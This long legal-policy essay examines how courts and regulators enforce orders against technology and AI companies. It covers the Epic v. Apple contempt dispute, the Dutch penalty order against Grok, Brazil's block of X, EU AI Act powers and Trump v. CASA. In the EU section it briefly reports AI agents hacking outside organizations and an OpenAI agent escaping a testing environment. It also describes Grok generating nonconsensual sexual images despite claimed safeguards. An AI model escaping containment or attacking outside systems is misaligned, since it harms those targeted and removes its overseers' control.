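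The Ninth Circuit upheld the contempt finding on 11 December 2025. It held that Apple's limits on buttons and on the wording of links violated the injunction's text. It assumed that Apple's other design restrictions complied with the text, but held that Apple had used them to defeat the order's purpose. The judges noted that "prohibit" can mean to "severely hinder", and that Apple had set a commission no sensible developer would pay. They also wrote that the injunction's text "does not address commissions at all", and relied on the order's spirit.

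The Ninth Circuit rejected the permanent ban on commissions because Apple could not end it by complying, which made it too much like a criminal punishment. Gonzalez Rogers could instead have banned commissions until Apple proposed a reasonable fee and she approved it. The Ninth Circuit sent the case back to her and recommended that Apple collect nothing until she had approved a fee.

On 6 May 2026 Justice Elena Kagan refused to suspend the ruling. On 30 June the Supreme Court agreed to hear the case, and in August it briefly paused the proceedings before Gonzalez Rogers, who had refused to pause them herself, according to Law360's *Apple Gets Brief Pause In App Store Case From High Court*.

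### Should judges enforce the spirit of an order?

In *Apple Inc. v. Epic Games, Inc* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court agreed to decide whether a judge may hold a company in civil contempt for violating an injunction's "spirit" when the text is silent about what the company did, or whether the order must clearly and unambiguously forbid that precise conduct. The justices declined to consider Apple's other argument, that *Trump v. CASA* barred an order protecting developers who had not sued.

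Apple's best argument is about fairness. In a civil contempt case, the judge who wrote the order usually also decides, without a jury, whether the company violated it and what the sanction should be. The order's text is one of the company's few protections against a judge who decides afterwards what the order was supposed to mean. The judge could have written the order more clearly, and if a company finds a gap, the judge can modify the order after a hearing so the company knows what it must do. Apple's *Reply Brief for Petitioner* argues that contempt is too serious a sanction to rest on a judge's later view of an order's spirit.

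Vague orders can also make companies that want to obey too cautious. A developer that might face contempt for violating the "spirit" of a safety order could cancel harmless products or research because it cannot tell what the order forbids. Smaller defendants, such as protest groups and local unions, would have even more reason to be cautious.

Limiting contempt to violations of an order's text can protect regulators too. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, a judge blocked the Interior Department's pause on deepwater drilling. The department soon imposed a nearly identical pause, and the judge held it in contempt. In *Hornbeck Offshore Services v. Salazar* (2013), the Fifth Circuit reversed the finding because the order had not forbidden a new pause. By the same reasoning, a government that lost a case over an AI safety rule could issue a similar rule without risking contempt,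 unless the judge had also forbidden that.

The Ninth Circuit's approach comes from a 2014 case about antiwhaling activists whom a court had ordered to stay 500 yards away from whaling ships. The activists transferred assets to another group so that it could continue the campaign, and the Ninth Circuit held them in contempt. An AI company could try something similar by handing a restricted model to an affiliate.

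Epic mainly argues that, if Apple won, a company could evade every order at least once without penalty. Epic warns in its brief of "a never-ending game of whack-a-mole", according to Law360's *'No Fair Ground Of Doubt'*, and argues that Apple plainly tried to get around the injunction. It relies on *McComb v. Jacksonville Paper Co.* (1949), in which a company under an order to obey federal wage law invented new ways to underpay its workers. The Supreme Court held that the company could not avoid contempt just because the order had not named each scheme. Apple answers that the order in *McComb* expressly covered every violation of the wage law, while the order against Apple covered only buttons, links and similar messages.

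The Court also pointed out in *McComb* that the company could have asked the judge what the order meant. This is a good answer to much of Apple's fairness argument, because Apple's staff were unsure in 2023 whether the injunction allowed a commission, and Apple had months to ask before it started charging one.

The justices could take a middle position, in which a judge reads an order's words in light of the dispute behind it and finds contempt only if no reasonable reading would allow what the company did. Apple might still lose under that test, because a rule that makes links pointless could reasonably count as "prohibiting" them. But the Ninth Circuit's "spirit" standard is hard to defend, because a company cannot tell from it where its obligations end. In September the Solicitor General, who represents the federal government at the Supreme Court, supported neither side but argued that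 violating an injunction's spirit is not the right standard, according to AppleInsider's *Amicus briefs show strong support of Apple's Epic arguments* (2026).

Apple filed its main brief in mid-September (Law360, *Apple Urges High Court To Nix App Store Contempt Order*), and Epic answered on 13 November. On 26 November, *32 States and D.C. Back Epic in Apple's Supreme Court Appeal* (Levytam, 2026) reported that a coalition led by Utah had filed in support of Epic. Spotify had also done so, as had Microsoft, which in 1997 had read a court order against it very literally. Outside groups file such briefs before the justices hear argument, and the Court had not ruled by then.

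The ruling will govern federal courts, but state courts have their own contempt law. In *Keitel v. Keitel* (1998), a divorce case, a Florida appeals court held that a judge cannot hold someone in contempt for violating a requirement that the order does not state. If Florida wins its injunction against OpenAI, a rule close to Apple's may therefore already apply.

### Writing an AI order that a judge could enforce

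Suppose a federal judge orders a developer not to "deploy any new model without adequate safeguards". Under a text-only rule, the developer could easily comply on paper, because the order does not clearly forbid several ways around it. The developer could give the model to selected customers and call this a preview rather than a deployment, retrain an old model and say that the result is not new, or add a filter that blocks a few dangerous phrases and call that adequate.

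The Ninth Circuit's approach would help with the preview, because the judge plainly meant to keep the model away from the public. It would help less with the filter. Everyone understood that the order against Apple was meant to let developers send customers elsewhere to pay, but experts disagree about which safeguards are adequate, so the developer could argue that there was a fair ground of doubt.

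The judge could write this instead:

1. The developer must not give anyone outside the company access to Model A, or to any model it makes by further training Model A, through any product, preview or partner.
2. This ban ends when Laboratory B reports that its testers tried 500 times over at least 14 days to get instructions for making a biological weapon from the model, and failed every time.
3. The developer must give Laboratory B the model and its safeguards within five days, and must keep those safeguards running after release.
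4. If the developer is unsure whether this order allows something, it must ask the court before doing it.
5. If the court finds that the developer has violated paragraph 1, the developer must pay $8 million for each day from the finding until Laboratory B confirms that outside access has ended.

The first paragraph avoids arguments over "deploy" and "new", and the second replaces "adequate" with a result that the laboratory can report. The fourth makes it much harder for the developer to claim later that it was confused. The fine is higher than the $7 million a day that the developer in the earlier example gained by disobeying. As *Bagwell* requires, the developer can end the fine, in this case by shutting off access. The test is in the order itself because of Rule 65.

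The new version still wouldn't cover a Model C that the developer trained from scratch, so a text-only judge would have to hold another hearing before restraining it. Adding "or any similar model" would make the order vague again. The judge could use the computing threshold in California's AI statute, though that would also cover some harmless models.

A judge would also need expert evidence to choose the number of attempts and the kind of test, and would rarely have it in the first days of a case. The easiest order to write quickly is a ban on releasing the model before a certain date. A text-only rule could therefore lead judges to write broader orders than AI companies would like, although companies could argue on appeal that a narrower order would have been enough.

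## Daily penalties, blocking orders and regulators outside the United States

Five years after Epic won its injunction against Apple, the two companies were still arguing about whether Apple had disobeyed it. Judges in many other countries can avoid some of that delay by setting the penalty for disobedience in the order itself.

Dutch judges can enforce an order against a company with a penalty payment, or *dwangsom*, a sum set in advance for each day or each breach. Once a bailiff has delivered the judgment, the company owes the money as soon as it disobeys. The money goes to the side that won the order, which can have a bailiff seize the company's assets to collect it. A company that denies the breach can go back to court, but the judge then only has to decide whether it obeyed, since the sum is already fixed. The judge can also reduce the penalty if obeying was impossible.

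A French judge who sets a similar penalty, an *astreinte*, usually fixes the final amount at a later hearing and may lower it. An American judge can also announce a daily fine in advance, but has to find the company in contempt before it owes anything.

### The Dutch order against Grok

In late December 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began letting users of the social network X edit pictures posted there. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including some 23,000 that appeared to show children. Offlimits, a Dutch foundation that fights online sexual abuse, wrote to the companies on 4 February 2026 and at first got no reply. On 19 February it applied to the Amsterdam District Court (2026) for an urgent ruling. The judge heard the case on 12 March and ruled on 26 March, 50 days after the letter.

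The judge barred xAI from using Grok, without explicit consent, to digitally undress people who live in the Netherlands, and from producing or offering child sexual abuse material there. X may not offer Grok on its platform while Grok is in breach. xAI, X Corp. and X's Irish company each owe €100,000 for every day or part of a day that they disobey, up to €10 million each.

The companies' lawyers wrote on 6 March that they "categorically reject" any suggestion that Grok could still make such images. Three days later, Offlimits used Grok to turn a photograph of a real man into a video of him undressing. The companies also argued that nobody could guarantee full compliance, which the judge thought inconsistent with their claim that the images were impossible to make. She found reasonable doubt about the safeguards, which made the case urgent enough for an order.

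Once Offlimits had shown one clear failure, the companies had to show that their safeguards worked, whereas an American plaintiff would have had to show that irreparable harm was likely. This difference may matter more for AI safety than the penalty, because an outsider can often make a model misbehave once but can rarely measure how often it will do so.

Offlimits could also sue more easily than the nonprofits in San Francisco. Dutch law lets a foundation sue to protect other people's interests, so it did not have to name a victim or show a loss of its own. The companies objected that users make the images and Grok is only a tool they use. The judge answered that xAI controls what Grok can do, so a court can order the company to prevent the images whether or not it is liable for them.

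The order has two weaknesses. First, it requires a result that no filter can guarantee, so a single user who tricks Grok could cost xAI €100,000. The judge replied that the companies would owe nothing if, as they claimed, the images were impossible to make, but that doesn't address their point that no safeguard is perfect. Second, the penalty is capped, and a company that preferred to pay would reach the cap after 100 days. Offlimits would then have to ask for a new penalty.

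Offlimits (2026) says that the ban applies worldwide, because Grok does not check where the people in its pictures live. That part of the order protects only Dutch residents, but xAI would probably find it easier to switch the function off than to identify them. The judge limited the order against X Corp., the American company, because a Dutch court could not rule on images of fictional children distributed abroad. The judgment took effect immediately. It is unclear whether the companies appealed or ever owed a penalty.

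### Brazil's block of X

A company may ignore a daily penalty if it thinks the court cannot collect. In 2024, X let fines build up in Brazil after it refused to obey Supreme Court Justice Alexandre de Moraes, who had ordered it to block accounts as part of investigations into disinformation and attacks on Brazil's democratic institutions. X closed its Brazilian office on 17 August, saying that Moraes had threatened to arrest its legal representative.

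On 28 August Moraes gave X 24 hours to name a new representative, which Brazilian law required. X refused, and on 30 August he ordered internet providers to block it across the country. More than 20 million people lost access. A panel of five justices unanimously upheld the block on 2 September.

Moraes also froze the Brazilian bank accounts of Starlink, the satellite internet business of Elon Musk's SpaceX. On 13 September he had 18.35 million reais (about $3.3 million) transferred from X's and Starlink's accounts to the treasury, most of it from Starlink. X named a representative a week later, blocked the user accounts as ordered and paid the remaining fines. Moraes lifted the block on X on 8 October, after 39 days. The fines totaled about 28.6 million reais, or a little over $5 million.

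X could easily have afforded that sum. Losing a large market to competitors probably did more to change its position, since the rival network Bluesky gained more than two million users in the first days of the block.

The objections to the block are serious. Moraes threatened anyone who used a VPN (software that hides a user's location) to reach X with a fine of 50,000 reais a day, more than an average Brazilian worker earned in a year. VPN users were not parties to the case, and one of the five justices, Luiz Fux, objected to fining them indiscriminately. Moraes also made Starlink pay X's fines because Musk controlled both companies, though Starlink was a separate company with other shareholders. Moraes himself led the investigations, issued the orders (some of them secret) and decided whether X had obeyed.

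Moraes's defenders can answer that X was openly defying a court and could have ended the block at any time by obeying, as it eventually did. That justifies pressure on X, but not the fines on users or the seizure of Starlink's money. A narrower order would still have cut X off from the Brazilian market. The panel's review within three days was a safeguard, though it came after the block had started.

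Blocking an AI company's website would work in much the same way, and would also disrupt businesses that had built the model into their products. It would do little about a danger inside the developer's lab, because a country cannot stop a training run abroad by cutting off its own users. A block can also be evaded, as in September, when X rerouted its traffic through Cloudflare, an internet services firm, and many Brazilians regained access until Moraes imposed another fine.

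### Ireland's quick agreement with X

The Irish Data Protection Commission supervises X's use of personal data for the whole European Union, because X's European company is in Dublin. In August 2024 the commission asked Ireland's High Court for an urgent order to stop X from training Grok on Europeans' public posts. Irish law allows such requests when people's rights need immediate protection.

On 8 August X agreed to suspend its use of posts it had processed between 7 May and 1 August, according to the Data Protection Commission's *The DPC welcomes X’s agreement to suspend its processing of personal data* (2024). On 4 September X made the promise permanent and the court closed the case. The promise was an undertaking to the court, so breaking it would be contempt.

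The threat of an order got a result within days, but a narrow one. The judge never decided whether the training was lawful, X paid no fine, and the promise covered less than three months of data. In April 2025 the commission opened a broader inquiry into X's use of European posts to train Grok.

### The European Commission's powers over AI models

The Irish regulator had to ask a judge first, but under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission, the EU's executive, can act on its own, and a company that wants to challenge its action has to go to court.

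The EU AI Act covers general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents, test these models, require a provider to reduce a risk, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled in the EU. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also fine a provider for misleading answers or for refusing access to a model (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

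The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure. The Commission can ask for the model's weights and for every level of access the provider's own employees have. It can also make the provider turn off logging, so the provider cannot see how the Commission is testing the model. Before fining a provider, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply.

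The Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens a case. It must find an apparent violation of the Act and an urgent "risk of serious damage" to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. A 3% chance of a catastrophe might meet this standard, though it would be too small under a literal reading of *Winter*.

A provider might challenge the interim power itself. The Commission created it in a procedural regulation based on parts of the Act about testing models and imposing fines, and the provider could argue that only the EU's legislature can grant such a drastic power.

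A provider that sues in the EU's General Court must obey the measure while the case is pending unless the court suspends it. For a suspension, the provider must show a plausible case, an urgent risk of serious and irreparable harm, and a balance of interests in its favor. EU courts rarely treat lost money as irreparable, so a developer losing only sales would probably have to keep its model off the market while it waited. The provider therefore bears most of the loss if the measure turns out to be a mistake. As in Brazil, the same institution investigates, issues the order and imposes the fine, but it cannot use the Act to fine a provider's ordinary users.

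The Commission has used a similar system against Microsoft. In 2004 it ordered the company to disclose much the same protocol information that the American consent order covered, and the court refused to suspend that part of the decision. Microsoft was slow to comply, so in 2006 the Commission charged it €280.5 million, or €1.5 million for each day of delay. The company didn't fully comply until October 2007. The American judge faced similar delays and extended her order instead.

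The Commission can now also impose daily penalties on some AI companies, under an article that the EU added to the Act in July 2026. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 75c* limits them to 5% of average daily turnover per day. A company with €20 billion in annual turnover could owe up to about €2.7 million a day, less than the developer in the earlier example gained by disobeying. The power covers AI systems that a company builds on its own model, such as ChatGPT, and systems that are part of very large platforms, such as Grok on X. It does not cover the models themselves. If the Commission ordered a model off the market and the provider kept selling other businesses access to it, the Commission would have to rely on a one-time fine.

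### How the Commission has used its powers

So far the Commission has mostly requested information. The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. They went to more than 30 providers and covered safety, security and copyright. On 11 September, after the incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a spokesman warned that the Commission "can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". By early December it had apparently neither done any of these things nor fined a provider under these powers.

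In October, Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, confirmed that the AI Office had sent questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about agents that had hacked outside organizations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) notes that legal experts dispute whether the Act applies. One difficulty is that the Act regulates providers that put models on the European market, while OpenAI's agent escaped from a testing environment.

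The AI Office also prefers to start with dialogue. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical dialogues with providers as its "first tool of choice" and reserves formal powers for when dialogue isn't enough. This may get better information from cooperative companies, but it makes enforcement slower than the law allows.

The Commission opened an investigation of X over the Grok scandal on 26 January 2026 under a different law, the Digital Services Act, which requires large platforms to assess and reduce risks. The Dutch court ruled two months later, but the Commission's investigation was still open in December. Vergnolle (2026) reports in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* that none of X's three annual risk reports had mentioned Grok as a potential risk, and describes intense pressure from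 the US administration to enforce the law less. A regulator that can act without a judge can also decide not to act, and outside groups such as Offlimits then need to be able to go to court themselves.

A ban on AI tools that make sexual images of people without their consent took effect across the EU on 2 December 2026. Minnesota has a similar ban, which xAI is challenging.

### Why American regulators more often need a court

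In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court limited the penalties that a federal agency can impose by itself. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, had accused George Jarkesy, a hedge fund manager, of misleading investors. One of the agency's own judges heard the case, and the SEC fined him and his firm $300,000. The Court held, six to three, that the Constitution entitled him to a jury because the penalty was meant to punish and the charge closely resembled an ordinary fraud claim.

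The ruling does not cover every penalty. In *Atlas Roofing* (1977), the Court let an agency fine employers without a jury for breaking workplace safety rules, because Congress had created duties that earlier law did not contain. A duty to report AI incidents might fall under that precedent. But an agency that accused a developer of lying about its safety tests would probably have to prove the accusation to a jury.

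The distinction could affect a bill that Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced on 24 September 2026. Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* that the bill would create an AI Safety Board with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. If the board imposed those penalties itself, developers could cite *Jarkesy* to challenge them. California's 2025 AI statute avoids that problem by having the attorney general sue for penalties of up to $1 million per violation, so a developer owes nothing until the state wins or settles.

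*Jarkesy* concerns penalties, so Congress has more room to let an agency stop something dangerous. The Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX by emergency order in March 2019, after two crashes, without asking a judge first. Congress could give an AI regulator a similar power to stop the release of models, with a right to quick review in court. The regulator might still fail to act on evidence of danger, as the aviation agency did when it let the planes keep flying before the second crash.

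## The dispute over universal injunctions

A government could misuse an emergency power to stop AI models, and a president could use executive power to weaken AI safety laws. Either way, the people affected would have to ask a court for an order against the government. Until June 2025, a single federal judge could protect everyone affected with a universal injunction, but federal courts now normally protect only those who sue.

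### What the Supreme Court decided

On 20 January 2025, President Trump signed an executive order denying birthright citizenship to children born in the United States if their mothers were there unlawfully or temporarily and their fathers were neither citizens nor permanent residents. Individuals, organizations and states sued, and judges in Maryland, Massachusetts and Washington State each blocked the order nationwide. The government asked the Supreme Court to limit the three injunctions to the people and states that had sued. It did not ask the justices to decide whether the executive order was lawful.

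The government largely won in *Trump v. CASA, Inc.*, which the Supreme Court decided by six votes to three on 27 June 2025. Justice Amy Coney Barrett's majority opinion rests on the Judiciary Act of 1789, which gave federal courts power over "all suits . . . in equity". Under the Court's precedents, this covers only the kinds of remedy that English courts of equity granted when the United States was founded, or close equivalents. Those courts generally limited their orders to the parties to a case. Barrett found no universal injunctions in America before the 20th century. She cited a study that counted about 127 from 1963 to 2023, 96 of them under the four presidents from George W. Bush to Joe Biden.

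The plaintiffs pointed to an old English device, the bill of peace, which let one lawsuit settle the rights of a whole group. Barrett answered that those groups were small and close-knit, and that the result bound every member, win or lose. In her view, the bill of peace developed into the class action, in which a few people sue on behalf of many with the same claim. In a class action, a judge must first find that the group is suitable and that its representatives will protect the others, while a universal injunction requires neither finding.

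Barrett also rejected the argument that the plaintiffs needed a universal injunction to get complete relief. She gave the example of a woman who sues a neighbor for playing loud music all night. The judge can help her only by ordering the neighbor to turn the music down, which also benefits everyone else on the street. But a pregnant woman challenging the citizenship order gets complete relief if her own child is a citizen, and protecting other children would not make that relief more complete. Complete relief is also the most a judge may grant, and a judge may grant less.

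The decision left three ways to get broad protection:

- People can bring a class action. On 10 July 2025, 13 days after the ruling, a New Hampshire judge provisionally approved a class of all the babies affected by the citizenship order and blocked it for them.
- Plaintiffs can ask for vacatur, in which a court cancels an agency's rule for everyone. The Administrative Procedure Act tells courts to "set aside" unlawful agency actions, and the justices did not decide whether that means canceling them for everyone.
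- States can argue that only a nationwide order would fully repair their own injuries. The states in this case said they would otherwise have to track the citizenship of children who moved across state lines. The Supreme Court left that question to the lower courts, and two appeals courts later upheld nationwide orders for the states.

The Supreme Court struck down the citizenship order itself on 30 June 2026.

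### Dissents and warnings

Justice Sonia Sotomayor's strongest point in dissent was that the government could lose every case, obey each order only for the few people who sued, and keep applying an illegal policy to everyone else. If it declined to appeal, the Supreme Court might never hear the question, because the winners have no reason to appeal. The government's lawyer promised to appeal in the citizenship cases, and the government did, but the ruling doesn't require it to do so next time. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson added that the burden would fall mostly on "the poor, the uneducated, and the unpopular", who are least able to sue.

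The government had a good argument against universal injunctions. Opponents of a policy could file in many courts, choose a sympathetic judge, and block the policy for everyone with a single win, so the government had to win every time. Even Sotomayor accepted that there may be good reasons not to issue such injunctions in a typical case.

Three justices in the majority wrote about what might happen next. Clarence Thomas wrote that judges must not use complete relief to bring the universal injunction back. Samuel Alito worried that judges would approve nationwide classes too easily, and that states would sue on their residents' behalf to get broader orders than any resident could. Brett Kavanaugh thought that a major federal policy should often have the same status nationwide while courts consider it, and that the Supreme Court should usually decide that status.

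### Did the ruling change much?

The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. CASA, Inc. and Nationwide Injunctions During the Second Trump Administration* (2025) counted 34 cases in which judges had issued nationwide injunctions against the administration before the ruling. A year later, the Congressional Research Service checked what had become of them:

| Status on 27 June 2026 | Cases |
|---|---|
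| Nationwide injunction still in force | 14 |
| Replaced by an order protecting a nationwide class | 2 |
| Class order, suspended by the Supreme Court | 1 |
| Narrowed to the plaintiffs | 2 |
| Suspended during an appeal | 2 |
| Canceled | 5 |
| Policy canceled under the Administrative Procedure Act | 2 |
| Policy struck down by the Supreme Court | 1 |
| Case dropped | 5 |

Only one of the five cancellations relied even partly on the new ruling. In four of the five dropped cases, the government had agreed to abandon what it was doing.

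Judges issued nationwide injunctions in 16 new cases in the year after the ruling, or fewer than one and a half a month, down from more than six a month before it. The ruling may not explain the whole drop, because other things changed too. The president signed 164 executive orders between his inauguration and the ruling, but only 104 in the following year. Relative to the number of executive orders, the drop was much smaller, from about one new injunction case for every five orders before the ruling to one for every six or seven after it. This comparison is rough, because some injunctions did not concern executive orders and others came months after the policy they blocked.

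To get the count, the researchers searched a legal database, read news reports and litigation trackers, and, for the second year, also reviewed every federal case citing the ruling. They left out orders for classes that a judge had already approved, and cancellations of agency rules unless the judge also issued an injunction. The Supreme Court left both available as substitutes, so the figure of 16 understates how often judges still blocked a policy for everyone.

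*In CASA You Missed It* (Sohoni, 2026) argues that the ruling closed one route to broad orders and left the others intact. Mila Sohoni, a Stanford law professor, had filed a brief supporting the plaintiffs. She notes that the Court based its decision on one statute, not the Constitution, so Congress could authorize universal injunctions and courts may still have broader powers under other laws. She also notes that the Supreme Court itself protected a class that no judge had yet approved when it stopped the government from deporting a group of detainees in May 2025. An analysis in Just Security also doubted that the ruling would matter as much as many people expected.

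Others think courts still reach too far. Brian Fitzpatrick, a law professor at Vanderbilt, has expressed "grave misgivings" about injunctions for provisional classes. In 2026 a federal appeals court suspended an order protecting people who observed or protested an immigration operation in Minnesota. The court called relief for such a broad, unapproved class "a universal injunction by another name".

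Sohoni seems right about the practical effect so far, since all three original citizenship cases still had orders with nationwide effect a year later. But the critics have a point about unapproved classes. If the government wins, the other class members are not bound and can bring the same challenge before a different judge, which is the same unfairness the government complained about in universal injunctions.

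Congress has considered going further. In April 2025 the House voted 219 to 213 for the No Rogue Rulings Act, which would generally stop district judges from issuing orders that protect people who have not sued. The bill makes an exception for some cases brought jointly by several states, which a panel of three judges would hear. Senator Grassley's Judicial Relief Clarification Act would also restrict courts' power to cancel agency rules. Neither had become law by July 2026. Every bill of this kind that the Congressional Research Service found predates the Supreme Court's decision. Most differ from the ruling in scope, so it did not make them pointless, but it may have made them seem less urgent. Any that have not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse.

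### If the federal government attacks state AI laws

A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order, but can pressure the state. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. He also told the Commerce Department to identify laws it considered too onerous, and states with those laws risked losing some of their federal broadband money.

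Suppose the federal government withheld money from three states because they required AI developers to report safety incidents. If two of them sued and won, a judge could give them complete relief by restoring their money. The third state would get nothing and might repeal its law to get its money back. It could file its own suit, but it could not rely on the others' victory, because the Supreme Court does not let new plaintiffs hold the federal government to a ruling that someone else won against it. Residents of the third state would struggle to sue in its place, because they would have to show that losing the reports was likely to cause them a concrete injury.

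The third state's residents might still benefit from the other two laws, since a safety framework that a developer publishes to satisfy California is available to everyone. But some AI laws protect people only in the state that passed them, as Minnesota's ban on "nudify" apps mostly does.

If a federal agency issued a rule that claimed to override state AI laws, a single state could ask a court to cancel the rule for everyone. This would not work against an executive order, because the Administrative Procedure Act does not cover the president, but it might work against the actions agencies take to carry out the order. The ruling left this option against agencies open, and Grassley's bill would restrict it, so the bill could matter more to AI safety than the ruling did.

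The limit should matter less if Congress creates a federal safety duty and the government unlawfully suspends it. A judge cannot order a developer to test its model before release for one plaintiff's benefit alone, because the developer either has to test it or doesn't. Sohoni gives the example of the 2020 census, where a court had to decide whether the form would include a citizenship question. A plaintiff with standing to challenge the suspension of a testing duty could therefore ask a judge to restore it completely. However, Thomas warned that some plaintiffs will have to accept less than complete relief. Finding a plaintiff with standing would also be difficult.

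### If a company attacks a state AI law

When an AI company sues to block a state law, the limit on universal injunctions helps the state. Barrett's opinion quotes a 1975 decision under which an injunction can block a contested law only for "the particular federal plaintiffs". In 2024, a year before Barrett's opinion, the Supreme Court let Idaho enforce a ban on gender-transition treatment for minors against everyone except the two teenagers who had sued.

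If xAI won its case against the Minnesota law, for example, the judge could protect xAI and leave the ban in force against every other nudify app. Most of those apps come from small companies that might never sue. Before the ruling, the judge might have suspended the whole law.

California's 2025 AI statute would gain less from the limit. Its main duties fall on a handful of the largest developers, all of which can afford their own lawyers. A trade association could also sue on behalf of its members, as NetChoice, whose members include Google and Meta, often does against state internet laws. The Supreme Court did not decide whether an order for an association can cover members the association has not named. A company that did not sue could wait for an appeals court to hold that the law violates the First Amendment, because federal judges in that region would then have to follow the decision.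 The limit might therefore give the state only a few more months of enforcement.

States have two other reasons not to rely on it. A company could sue in state court, where the Judiciary Act of 1789 does not apply. The Justice Department could also sue a state directly. It would argue that enforcing the law against anyone injures the federal government, so complete relief would probably mean blocking the entire law.

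The ruling may help states more through one sentence about harm. To explain why the government needed quick relief, Barrett quoted an earlier opinion saying that a state suffers "a form of irreparable injury" whenever a court stops it from enforcing its laws. Under Posner's formula, a judge must count this harm to the defendant whenever a company asks for an early order against a state AI law. The sentence also helps a state that has lost and wants the order suspended during an appeal. The Congressional Research Service found that several courts cited this language when they denied or limited injunctions.

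The sentence should not change the outcome when a company has a strong case against a law. The company can reply that a state has no legitimate interest in enforcing an unconstitutional law, as Sotomayor argued about the citizenship order. If a judge thinks a law probably censors speech, the state's injury will not stop the judge from blocking it. The sentence could matter when the legal question is close, as it often will be with new AI safety laws.

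### Why the ruling barely affects orders against AI companies

The ruling was about orders against a government, but its reasoning about parties could also apply to orders against companies. Many AI orders, however, resemble an order to turn down loud music, which helps all the neighbors even if only one sued. If a judge stops a company from training a dangerous model because it threatens one plaintiff, everyone else is safer too. Thomas accepted that orders against public nuisances are among the exceptions where a remedy cannot be divided.

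Orders that a government wins are also fairly secure. When Florida sues on the public's behalf, for example, it can ask for an order protecting all Floridians. The orders against Facebook and against Google in the search case came from government lawsuits. Florida's case against OpenAI and the nonprofits' case in San Francisco are in state courts, which the ruling does not bind.

The complete-relief rule could limit what a private lawsuit achieves when a company can switch off the disputed feature for one person. Suppose a mother asks a federal judge to make a chatbot company check the ages of all its users because her son talked to the chatbot about suicide. The company could offer to block her son's account instead, and the judge might have to accept. Other parents would need their own orders. If the mother won a final judgment, those parents might be able to use its findings against the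 company, which they could not do against the federal government.

The obvious alternative is a class action, but OpenAI's terms for American consumers require private arbitration for most disputes and forbid class actions. People who never agreed to the terms, such as the victims of a user's harassment, are better placed to sue together.

Even when an order protects everyone in practice, only the plaintiff can normally enforce it. In the music example, another neighbor who is still kept awake by the music has to file her own suit. The plaintiff could also settle with an AI company and agree to end the order, and the other people the order had protected would have no say.

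### Apple's argument for a wider limit

Apple wanted the courts to apply the ruling to orders against companies. At a hearing in October 2025, it cited the ruling when it asked the Ninth Circuit to throw out the order on App Store commissions, according to Bloomberg Law's *Apple Seeks Reprieve in Epic App Store Fight* (2025). It lost, and raised the argument again in its petition to the Supreme Court.

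Apple complained that Epic had sued alone, without bringing a class action, but won an order covering millions of developers around the world who sell apps in the American App Store. Apple argued that Epic had never shown why it needed an order protecting companies such as Microsoft and Spotify. Other developers had brought a class action and settled it without ending Apple's rule against steering customers elsewhere. Apple accused the Ninth Circuit of inventing an exception for competition cases and then extending it to California's Unfair Competition Law.

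The Ninth Circuit had explained in 2023 why Epic needed broad protection. Epic runs its own game store and earns money when other developers' customers buy there. If Apple could stop those developers from telling customers about other places to buy, Epic would lose sales, so an order protecting only Epic's own apps would not fully repair its injury. This is a reasonable use of the complete-relief rule, but it does not easily justify an order covering every app. Apple pointed out that only about 100 developers distributed apps through Epic's store at the time of the trial.

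Epic Games (2026) replied that Apple had already made its objection to a "universal injunction" in a 2023 petition, which the Supreme Court declined to hear. The Court again declined to consider the objection when it took up the contempt question in June 2026. Refusing to hear an argument is not a ruling against it, so another company can raise it in a different appeals court.

If a court accepted this argument, the main effect would be on private lawsuits over products. A woman who sued xAI in federal court because Grok had undressed her in a picture might win an order that covered only pictures of her. Private plaintiffs in American federal courts could win an order as broad as the Amsterdam court's, which a foundation won for everyone living in the Netherlands, only if the victims could form a class. Companies would have less reason to fix a product for everyone if they could satisfy each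 order by adding the plaintiff's name to a filter.

Apple's argument would have much less effect on an order that halts training or delays a release, because a company cannot do either for only one plaintiff. It would not affect government lawsuits or state courts. It might improve some private cases by leading plaintiffs to file class actions, in which the other victims have a lawyer with a duty to represent them and a judge has to approve any settlement that binds them.

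### What the limit costs and saves

Limiting universal injunctions would harm AI safety most when the federal government tries to weaken state laws and some states don't sue. Some states probably wouldn't, because attorneys general often decide along party lines whether to challenge a president. A state led by the president's party might pass an AI safety law and then give it up without suing. The harm would be smaller if the larger states kept similar laws, and smaller still if a court could cancel the federal policy for everyone.

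The main benefit of limiting universal injunctions is that one company can no longer so easily suspend a state AI law for its whole industry. This matters most for laws that cover many small developers. For the largest developers, the limit may only gain some time, but even a few months can matter if a company then has to report an incident or publish a safety framework before releasing its next model.

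The limit on universal injunctions probably helps AI safety slightly for now, because states have written most of the American laws that specifically address AI safety, and companies are the most likely challengers. That could change if the federal government starts withholding money from these states on a large scale. The limit has almost no effect on court orders that stop a developer from building or releasing a model.

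## Security bonds and the price of asking for an order

A company that obeys an early order and later wins the case still bears the cost of having obeyed. In federal court, Rule 65(c) is meant to shift that loss to the plaintiff. As reprinted in the U.S. Code (2010), it lets a judge issue a restraining order or preliminary injunction "only if the movant gives security". The judge sets the amount they consider proper to cover the "costs and damages" of anyone the order wrongly restrains.

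The rule exempts the federal government, so the FTC could get an early order against an AI developer without posting a bond. If the FTC then lost at trial, the developer would have no bond to collect. The rule also doesn't cover permanent injunctions, because courts issue them only after the plaintiff has won.

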